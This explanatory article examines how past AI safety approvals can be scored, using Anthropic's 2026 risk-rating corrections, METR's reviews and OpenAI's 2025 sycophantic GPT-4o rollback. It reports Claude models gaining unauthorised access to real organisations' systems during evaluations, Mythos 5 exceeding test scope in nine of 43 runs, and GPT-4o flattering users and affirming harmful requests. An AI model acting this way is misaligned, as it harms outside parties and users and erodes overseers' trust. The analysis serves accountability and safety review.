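# Checking past AI safety approvals: scheduled re-review and the calibration of approvers

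## What it means for a low-risk judgment to be wrong

An AI safety approval is a decision to put an AI model into use after judging that the risk of serious harm is low. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, make such decisions many times a year. Each decision contains a forecast that people can later compare with what happened. The usefulness of that comparison depends on what counts as a mistake, which is not obvious for a judgment about risk.

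An approver is a person or panel with authority to release a model inside the company or to the public. The approver relies on a risk call, which is a recorded judgment, in words or as a probability, of how likely a stated harm is. A low-risk classification is a risk call that puts a model or a use in a class needing fewer safeguards or less review. In a triggered review, people reopen an old risk call in response to an incident or a disclosure, while in a scheduled re-review they reopen old calls on dates fixed in advance.

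### How a company approves a model

Most of the procedure is in public documents called frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now build on them.

Staff first test the model for dangerous abilities and compare the results with written thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the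 decision. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remains the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, subject experts draft the report, colleagues look for weak points in it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. Each threat assessment ends with a label, and in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) the labels ranged from "very low" to "low".

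Anthropic's policy already includes a limited form of scheduled re-review. If the company starts using a significant new model internally between two reports, it has to discuss in the next report how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what has come to light since. The policy doesn't require the company to count errors or give a score.

### Three senses of "wrong"

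In an invented case, a panel approves a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on customers' computers. The panel records a 2% chance that the agent will permanently destroy some customer's data within twelve months. The company uses "low" for anything under 5%, so the agent gets that label.

A low-risk judgment can be called wrong because harm followed, as when the agent wipes a customer's records in the fourth month. Most people mean this by "wrong," and it is usually the only kind of wrong judgment the public sees.

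**A fact the call relied on was false.** According to the panel's file, a filter blocks deletion commands on every account, but the filter was off for a tenth of accounts on the day the panel signed. Even if nobody lost any data, the call was wrong in this sense from the first day, and a reviewer with access to the system logs could have found the error within the week. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a real gap like this one, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

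**A better measurement puts the risk above the label.** Six months later, the company's testers have learned to elicit more of the agent's capabilities, and their new estimate is 8%. The original label was too low, even though everything in the file was true and the panel used it sensibly.

A low-risk judgment can be followed by harm even if its premises were true, and it can rest on a false premise without any harm following. For example, an agent might wipe a customer's data even though every filter worked and every estimate was sound, or a filter might be off for a year without anyone losing a file. To know whether harm followed, a reviewer has to wait and trust that someone would have noticed it. Finding a false premise requires the original approval file, the logs and permission to look at them. A later measurement helps only if it is better than the old one, which people may dispute.

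Re-testing will probably raise estimates of what a model can do more often than it lowers them. Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that a test of a model's abilities gives a lower bound, since users may later draw out more through extra training or better tools. If estimates do tend to rise, a company that re-tests diligently will look worse than one that doesn't.

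A low-risk judgment can be poorly supported without being wrong. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 judgment that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. They agreed partly because of evidence that Anthropic could not have had when it made the judgment, including months of public use after release without a credible report of the model automating any dangerous field.

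### Why one outcome settles so little

The panel's 2% estimate could have been correct even though the coding agent wiped the records. A 2% event happens about once in fifty tries, so a company that makes fifty such estimates correctly should expect about one harm. A single harm can refute only an estimate of zero, but it can still be evidence that an estimate was too low. If a dissenting colleague had put the risk at 20%, the harm would have been ten times as likely on the colleague's estimate as on the panel's. That would be real evidence for the colleague, and anyone who already half believed the colleague should now lean that way.

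A second invented model answers customers' questions for a bank. The panel estimates a 2% chance that it will show one customer another's account within a year, and the year passes without a leak. The chance of a year without a leak was 98% if the panel was right, but it would still have been 80% if the true risk was 20%. The result therefore favours the panel's estimate over the 20% figure by only about 1.2 to 1. That is almost no evidence, and it is even weaker if some leaks go unnoticed.

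Approvers are hard to judge by results because almost every approval of a risk that really is low will be followed by no incident, and so will most approvals of a risk that is ten times too high. Reviewers can start to distinguish the two by their outcomes only when they pool many approvals.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If an approver is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they put at 10% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to cases where the event happens than to cases where it does not. The base rate is how often the event occurs in a defined group of comparable cases.

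An approver can be well calibrated without being able to discriminate between riskier and safer cases, and vice versa. Suppose harm followed five of 100 approvals, a base rate of 5%. An approver who wrote 5% on every file would be perfectly calibrated, but the numbers would be useless for deciding which model needs stronger safeguards. An approver who wrote 40% on the five files where harm followed and 20% on the other 95 would discriminate perfectly, but would have predicted 21 harms in total instead of five.

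A base rate depends on how the group is defined. An approver could group the coding agent with all the models its company has released, of which 1% caused a serious loss, or with agents that can change customers' files, of which 10% did. Both base rates are correct, so an approver who picks the group after seeing the outcome can make nearly any call look reasonable.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

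Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of judgments, pᵢ is the probability the approver gave in case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always writes 50% scores 0.25. Here are the calculations for five invented approvals, each with a stated harm and a one-year limit.

| Model approved | Probability given | Did the harm happen? | Squared difference |
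|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 0.02 | No (0) | 0.0004 |
| Bank assistant | 0.05 | No (0) | 0.0025 |
| Medical note-taker | 0.10 | No (0) | 0.0100 |
| Trading agent | 0.30 | Yes (1) | 0.4900 |
| Tutoring model | 0.03 | No (0) | 0.0009 |

The squared differences add up to 0.5038, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of about 0.101. Someone who wrote 2% on all five files would have scored about 0.192. The approver did better by giving the trading agent, the one that went wrong, a much higher probability than the rest.

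This sum has two problems when harms are rare. The trading agent alone supplies 97% of the total, so the score mostly reflects one case. And if the trading agent had caused no harm, the rival would have had the better score, 0.0004 compared with about 0.021 for the approver. In a year without harms, the most complacent approver gets the best score, and an approver who writes 0% for every case gets a perfect one.

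Over the long run, the score rewards approvers for writing down the chance of harm they actually believe. Suppose an approver believes the chance is q but writes p. The approver should then expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

The same formula shows that the Brier score barely rewards accuracy when probabilities are low. If the true chance is 2% and the approver writes 0.2%, the understatement adds only 0.018², or about 0.0003, to the expected penalty, even though a tenfold understatement is a grave error when the harm would kill thousands of people.

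### The low-risk error rate

Many approvals come with no probability, only a class. For these a simpler measure is available. The low-risk error rate is the share of low-risk classifications later found wrong under a definition written beforehand:

low-risk error rate = low-risk calls found wrong ÷ all low-risk calls examined

Suppose three of a company's low-risk judgments turn out to be wrong. If the company made 12 such judgments and examined them all, the error rate is 25%. If it made and examined 300, the rate is 1%. News reports and incident databases can reveal the three errors but not the total number of judgments, and without that total nobody can tell whether an approver was careless or just made many judgments.

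Triggered reviews also undercount errors, the numerator of the error rate, because reviewers open only the files where something came to light and every unopened file counts as correct by default. A company with 300 low-risk judgments could instead examine 40 chosen at random. If three of the 40 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 7.5%, which includes errors that never caused an incident.

Reviewers have to define "wrong" before they count errors, because the three senses give different counts. Those 40 files might contain no harms, three false premises and five risk estimates that later testing raised above the label. The error rate is then 0%, 7.5% or 12.5%, and a company that picks the definition afterwards will be tempted to pick the one that gives 0%. Thresholds also change. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a later Anthropic report, Zvi (2026) predicted that if a model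 technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event. This is only one writer's prediction, but Anthropic did revise its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, so a reviewer would at least need the wording in force on the day of the judgment.

A low error rate can also come from excessive caution. An approver who classes nearly every model as high-risk, including harmless ones, will make few low-risk judgments and get few of them wrong. Anyone using the rate would also want to know how often models classed as high-risk turned out not to need the extra safeguards.

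### Labels that nobody can score

Reviewers can score a risk judgment against outcomes only if it states a probability, a time limit and a defined event. Suppose a company rates the risk of "serious misuse" as "very low", and two years later a criminal uses the model to rob 400 people. The company can reply that "very low" never meant zero, that the rating described the situation at release, or that 400 robberies fall short of what it meant by "serious misuse". All three replies might be sincere, but the approval record gives reviewers no way to check them.

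Current practice provides some of what is needed to check a low-risk judgment. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That event is defined clearly enough to use, but "sufficiently minimize" has no number attached. Anthropic's February 2026 summary gives no probability or time limit beside its labels, and the company says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats. The summary does divide the risk of AI sabotage into eight pathways, several of which end in something more concrete, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. Such events would be easier to define and date than a catastrophe.

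A label can also mix up the estimated risk with confidence in that estimate. By Zvi's account, Anthropic's argument in its August 2026 report pointed to a very low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, but the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain. A reader who sees only the label can't tell whether Anthropic raised its estimate or became less confident in it.

Anthropic based its judgment about automated research mainly on a staff survey. Sixteen employees answered whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The question specified an event and a time limit, but the lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which the form defined as less than a 50% chance. METR noted that the answers left the risk anywhere between 0% and 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1%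 would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was 49%, even though their Brier scores would have been 0.0001 and about 0.24 if the event didn't happen. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people write any percentage.

Five of the sixteen at first gave a higher answer than "Unlikely". Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had only summaries to go on, and it warned that people may feel pushed to give reassuring answers in a conversation. The first answers are the ones to keep for scoring.

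### The criticism, and the case for words

In April 2025 Collman and two colleagues, writing under their own names in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. None of the frameworks stated how much residual risk the company would accept or provided for estimating any probabilities. The writers wanted a process that produces well-calibrated estimates, before and after safeguards, for dangers the company has thought of and for those it hasn't, though they did not insist that the framework itself include numbers. They argued that even a guess would do, because 20%, 2% and 0.2% chances of disaster call for very different actions.

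They also rewrote some of the companies' sentences, putting back words such as "we believe" and "we assess" where a company had stated its own estimate as a fact. This matters for scoring because "the standard is appropriate" has no author and no degree of confidence, while "we believe the standard is appropriate" is at least attributed to someone.

The writers think that advanced AI will most likely end in disaster, and they expect honest numbers to embarrass the companies, so they are not neutral. They also reviewed a 2023 OpenAI framework that the company has since replaced. But the narrower finding about missing numbers does not depend on their outlook. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company got less than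 25% for defining its risk tolerance, meaning the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. The scores are based on what the documents commit a company to, and a company may keep better figures in private.

Anthropic has come closest to explaining why it describes risk in words. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company wrote that AI is developing too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It therefore asks for a strong argument that the model is safe, and it concedes that companies may differ a lot on what makes a good risk assessment. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) adds that confidently ruling out one threshold for automated AI research now requires assessments that are "more subjective than we would like".

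Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools of 2021. A harm that has never happened has no useful base rate, so a figure of 0.5% for it might suggest more precision than anyone has.

These are good reasons not to fix the tests years ahead and to distrust any single number, but they are weaker reasons for writing no number at all. An approver who signs off on "very low" presumably has some range in mind, and even a wide range with a date on it would give a later reviewer something to check. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that "quantitative predictions may become necessary", and it introduced its Risk Reports in February 2026 as documents that "quantify risk". The figures would not have to be public. Collman and colleagues would accept numbers that a company shares only in closed sessions,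 provided the auditors and regulators present can recognise a bad estimate and have the power to stop the work.

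## Anthropic's correction of its February 2026 risk rating

In August 2026 Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating of the risk that its models would help someone obtain a known type of chemical or biological weapon, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It had learned that one of the main safeguards had been off for part of its traffic. The Next Web remarked that it is uncommon for a safety report to correct the previous one. Anthropic published enough detail for outsiders to follow how the mistake arose and how staff looked for its consequences.

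### The February ratings

The February report was the first of the risk reports that Anthropic expected to publish every three to six months. It gave risk ratings under four headings, covering everything the company does, including models that only its own staff use.

| Threat | What the rating covers | February rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
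| Automated research | Models speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power or, if they have dangerous goals, cause catastrophes themselves | Very low |
| Known weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources use a model to get chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel weapons | Better-resourced groups make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

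Each rating describes the risk that remains with safeguards in place, so Anthropic had to judge correctly both what its models could do and whether the safeguards worked. For known weapons, the company relied on classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. It also listed payments to people who find ways around the safeguards, manual vetting of users who are exempt from the classifiers, and protection against theft of the models. Anthropic wrote that, with all four risks low, its development and release of models so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test".

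Anthropic published the second report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. It was still the latest report at the start of December 2026. If Anthropic keeps to its timetable, it will publish the next one by mid-February 2027.

### The traffic that the February report left out

Anthropic pays people to talk to its models and judge the answers, and it uses those judgments in training. Many of these people work for outside vendors. In May 2025 the company first released models with classifiers to guard against their use for biological weapons. From then until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms used for this feedback work. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

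The great majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even "CB-1 threat actors", apparently its term for the individuals and small groups in the table's third row. It thinks such a person could probably have found work with one of the vendors. The safeguards listed in February had included manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers, but about 50,000 people were exempt and Anthropic had left the vetting to others.

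Anthropic explains that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging on these platforms. Staff watching for warnings would have seen none, just as they would have if the classifiers had been running and nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

The rating Anthropic published in February therefore rested on a premise that had been false for nine months. A reviewer can find this kind of error without waiting for harm. Listing every route by which people reach the models, then testing each safeguard on each route, would have given a reviewer a good chance of finding the gap in February. Checking only the report's reasoning would probably not have revealed it, because that reasoning concerned the routes Anthropic had thought of.

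Nobody outside the company can tell how big the correction is. If "very low" meant a chance below 1% and "low" meant 1% to 5%, correcting Anthropic's estimate from 0.8% to 1.2% would move the label by one step, and so would correcting it from 0.1% to 4.9%. The first correction would multiply the estimate by 1.5 and the second by 49.

### Rereading the old conversations

Because it had no logs, Anthropic used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check every message that a person had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about nine for every million exchanges.

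Staff sorted these conversations by source. Anthropic's own teams, who use the same platforms, had produced 757, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read all of the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming group. They saw no clear sign of worrying misuse, but a handful of the conversations could have served both legitimate and harmful purposes.

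This is good evidence about the 62 transcripts and weaker evidence about the others. Even if 34 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been cases of real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The number of dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag matters more, since staff read only the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic could estimate that from the red-teaming records. The people who ran those exercises know which conversations were attempts to get dangerous biological help, so Anthropic could count how many the search caught. A clean result would be much more convincing if the search catches 95% of such attempts than if it catches 40%.

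Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised the February rating. A rating is a judgment of how likely harm was, and 50,000 people with unfiltered access were a hazard in February whether or not any of them later abused it. Leaving the rating alone because nothing happened would have meant judging the forecast by an outcome that depended partly on luck.

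The correction doesn't settle whether the people who set the February rating should have known better. Anyone scoring these raters would need to find out who at the company knew that the platforms ran without classifiers, and whether the raters had asked. They are at fault if they had the information and overlooked it, but if an engineer had written it down in 2025 and nobody passed it on, the fault lies mostly in how the company gathers information for its reports.

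Anthropic wrote that the discovery also points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It already knew of one similar issue on the same platforms. In April 2026 an outside tip led the company to a few contractors who had obtained access to models beyond their assigned work. For about two weeks this included Mythos Preview, among its most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took the models themselves or any customer data. If Anthropic was right about unknown issues, it had reason to be less sure of all four February ratings, not just the one it corrected.

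### The misalignment rating

Anthropic also raised its rating for the risk it had called sabotage in February, and renamed the category "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. This rating also went from "very low" to "low", and it got most of the press coverage. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised it because of a series of recent cybersecurity incidents.

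Anthropic's "low" rating covered the models it had by July and was not a correction of the February rating. Anthropic wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". In a later system card, the document that accompanies a new model, it attributed the "low" rating to increased uncertainty after the incidents.

Anthropic set out the arguments behind this rating as eight claims, which are more explicit than the label. Several give a rough probability in words. For instance, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour, and "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm if they did. Multiplying the chance of hidden misalignment by the chance that the safeguards fail gives the risk from this source, but the result depends on what the words mean. If "very unlikely"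 is 1% and "somewhat likely" is 70%, the risk is 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3%. If the phrases mean 5% and 55%, it is 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2.3%. Both readings are reasonable, but the second gives more than seven times the risk of the first.

A small mistake in June shows how easily "low" and "very low" can be confused. Anthropic (2026) had described the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as "low" in the summary of their system card and as "very low" in the body. On 25 June it corrected the summary to "very low". Seven weeks later it published the Risk Report that raised its misalignment rating to "low". Someone who tracked only the summaries would have counted two changes in the rating that summer, although the first only corrected an editing error.

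Anyone scoring the people who made the February judgments should count the weapons rating as an error, because Anthropic now gives a different answer for the same month. The sabotage rating can't be counted as right or wrong until someone reviews it again using later evidence about that period, some of which already exists.

### The search of old evaluation logs

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, this prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which made the search a triggered review of old tests.

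The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes as records of cybersecurity evaluations during which Anthropic believed that Claude could have reached the internet. The search found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July.

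In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had left out and that also turned out to involve internet access. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, just under 2%, with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, and the search found no other incidents as serious as the four already known.

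All four happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, which is normal for such tests.

The February weapons rating and the July search both missed problems in material Anthropic had left out of its checks. In February, it checked its safeguards on the traffic it thought mattered, and in July it searched the transcripts in which it thought Claude could have been online. Staff found the missing transcripts only because they had to prepare a complete set for someone else, which is an argument for having outsiders request records even if they never find anything themselves.

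The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model on which the February sabotage rating focused. When Anthropic rated that risk "very low but not negligible", its logs already showed that this version had broken into a real system, but nobody had noticed. The rating is arguably still defensible, because evaluators had told the model that nothing it touched was real, and the rating concerned catastrophes, which this was not. But Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August because of incidents like this one. If they justify more uncertainty about the July models, the January incident should justify at least some about the February models.

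The 141,000 transcripts are a poor basis for an error rate because the company chose them by guessing, wrongly, where trouble might be. A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, provides a better one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise (21%), Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards were off. The rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the number of runs is known and the conditions were the same throughout, so another group could repeat the test on a later model and compare the results.

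### METR's outside reviews

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk judgments between March and November 2026. In March it reviewed a separate document, Anthropic's 11 February report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using an unredacted copy and other materials from the company. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but that there were problems in its reasoning. METR disagreed mainly about how likely the company's alignment assessment was to detect a misaligned model. Neither organisation knew about the January incident then. Its later discovery gives METR's doubt some support, because Anthropic had relevant evidence about the model's behaviour that its assessment had not uncovered.

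Anthropic revised the sabotage report while METR was reviewing it, and METR published a review of each version with a list of the differences. Readers can therefore see which claims Anthropic was making on which day, and they would need this information to score the judgment.

The May review concerned the February rating for automated research. METR accepted the rating but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The reviewers also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". The survey included only sixteen people, so one answer is about 6% of the total.

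The rating for automated research may thus have been correct but poorly supported in February. The rating for known weapons turned out to be wrong, even though it had a much clearer factual basis in a list of working safeguards. Scoring approvers only on whether their ratings are later upheld would therefore rank those who judged automated research higher, while scoring them on the quality of their evidence might well reverse that ranking.

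The October review was lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic checked the review. Anthropic's mistake in February was forgetting to mention a platform. Reviewers who work only from the company's report have little chance of finding such an omission, though they can find gaps in its argument.

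METR had much more information in November, when Anthropic shared a private version of the report along with extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

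In August Anthropic had reported that its models were still below the threshold. It defined the threshold as twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed up the work, and said it was less confident than before that the models had not reached it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and the company described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests could no longer help determine whether the models had reached the threshold, because the models already scored near the top.

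If METR's suspicion is correct, Anthropic misclassified its models but judged the danger correctly. Whether that counts as an error depends on how reviewers define an error beforehand. It probably should count for a low-risk classification, since an early warning is meant to come before the danger. METR's judgment will be hard to score because "plausible" could mean 15% or 60%.

The November review came almost four months after the date it covers, so it could correct the record but had no influence on how Anthropic used those models in the summer. A rule change now lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, demand an outside audit of a Risk Report. The Trust had not done so when the August report came out.

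### Claude's review of the draft

Anthropic also had one of its own models review the misalignment section before publication. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or over-redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. The Next Web reports that the model began its review by acknowledging a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing a judgment about Claude models. Mythos 5 was also one of the two models the section was mainly about, which made the conflict more direct.

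The review called the section candid and largely faithful but raised three criticisms. One part was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data, which makes the tests less informative. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that the review considered among the most informative about the model's alignment, though the company could have published a more general version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have deserved more detail if there had been more time, but it published the report unchanged.

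The favourable verdict is weak independent evidence. The section examines whether the models might be misaligned in ways that nobody has detected, and a model with that problem might also write a favourable review. The criticisms are more useful because people with the same access can check them. For example, they can check whether the data mechanism failed repeatedly, regardless of who made the claim.

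According to the review, the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Anyone scoring approvers would want to know this, but the rating alone doesn't show it. If Anthropic recorded who argued for "very low", who argued for "low", and why, it could check a year later whose judgment had held up better. Without that record, it can score only the final rating, which is the same for everyone involved.

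### Whether "low" kept its meaning

Comparing "low" in August with "very low" in February assumes that the scale stayed the same, but the wording of the risk category changed after February. The category that Anthropic called sabotage in February covered tampering that raises the risk of "catastrophic outcomes". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an interim report from April on Mythos Preview, instead uses "significantly harmful outcomes". More events fit the April wording, so the risk it describes would be higher even if the models were identical. SiliconANGLE described the August category as covering smaller hazards than weapons, while The Next Web wrote of catastrophic harm.

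Anthropic said in February that it would assess both the risk its systems add to the risk from other companies' systems and the risk if the whole industry behaved as Anthropic does, but the summary gives only one label for each threat. If rivals release equally capable models, Anthropic's added risk falls while the risk across the industry rises, and a reader couldn't tell from the label which of the two had changed.

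The threshold for novel weapons changed more visibly. It used to apply to AI that can "significantly help" the people who might build such weapons, and it now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet significantly help well-resourced groups. By August, it thought that its models might be giving significant help to the relevant groups, but it reported that they did not meet the new threshold. A reviewer using the February wording would probably record that the models may have met the old one.

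A company may have good reasons to change a threshold. Even a textbook might "significantly help" a weapons builder, and a company that finds its wording too broad should be free to improve it. Anthropic also listed both threshold changes near the front of the August report. But after the wording changes, a company can't compare its ratings over time unless it also keeps applying the old test for a while. Anthropic could rate all four February risks again, using both the February and the August definitions. Any difference between the two new ratings would come from the definitions, and any difference between the original rating and the new one under the February definitions would come from better information or a change in judgment.

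This problem affects the correction to the weapons rating less than the others, because Anthropic changed its answer about a specific month for a specific reason. On any sensible scale, fifty thousand people without filters are a bigger risk than none. It is unclear whether the people who wrote "low" in August would also have written "low" in February if they had known about the platforms, or whether the summer's incidents had made them more cautious in general.

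Publishing a correction like this can also hurt a company's reputation. The Next Web put the 133 million exchanges in its headline and noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking companies by the errors they admit would therefore put Anthropic last, below companies that may never have looked for any. But Zvi, who had been sceptical of the reports at first, thought moderately better of Anthropic afterwards, provided that it was not silently leaving out the worst mistakes. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad as these but had not expected the company to disclose all of them.

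## OpenAI's review of its decision to release a sycophantic model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's approvers had released the update despite a warning from their own testers, whereas Anthropic's raters had missed a fact when they set their February 2026 weapons rating.

### Five days in April

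The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

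AI researchers call this fault sycophancy: the model tries to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's own interests. The updated GPT-4o also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

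OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The short first one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers. The testers' warning appears only in the longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a computer outage (Willison, 2025).

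### How the update passed review

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and this signal can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

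Before the release, staff ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results "generally looked good". They also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like the new version. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

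OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the trial users had reacted well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The evidence for releasing the model was weaker than it looked. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while and OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Good test results were therefore almost no evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up clicks, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to get those clicks, so a flattering model would probably have done well. A reviewer could have noticed both problems on 23 April, before anyone knew how the release would turn out.

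The approvers had some justification for releasing the model. They expected a subtle change and could undo it in about a day, and a company that holds back every update someone finds slightly off may hold back a lot of good ones.

### The forecasts inside the approval

OpenAI has published no probabilities for this decision, but the approval makes sense only if the approvers believed something like the following.

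| Implicit prediction | Evidence at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the behaviour that matters | Good scores on the fixed prompts | Wrong |
| A model that trial users like will serve users in general | The A/B test | Wrong, though the trial may have measured liking correctly |
| The testers' unease doesn't point to a serious fault | None given | Wrong |
| People will barely notice the change | OpenAI's own expectation | Wrong |
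| Staff can catch and undo a mistake quickly | Not stated | Mostly right: the rollback began four days after the rollout started |

The testers did better than either the fixed prompts or the A/B test. But "slightly off" is a weak forecast, because it would have fitted just as well if the model had turned out to be curt or long-winded. People who know an outcome also tend to see it as more foreseeable than it was (hindsight bias), which can make a vague remark look like a warning.

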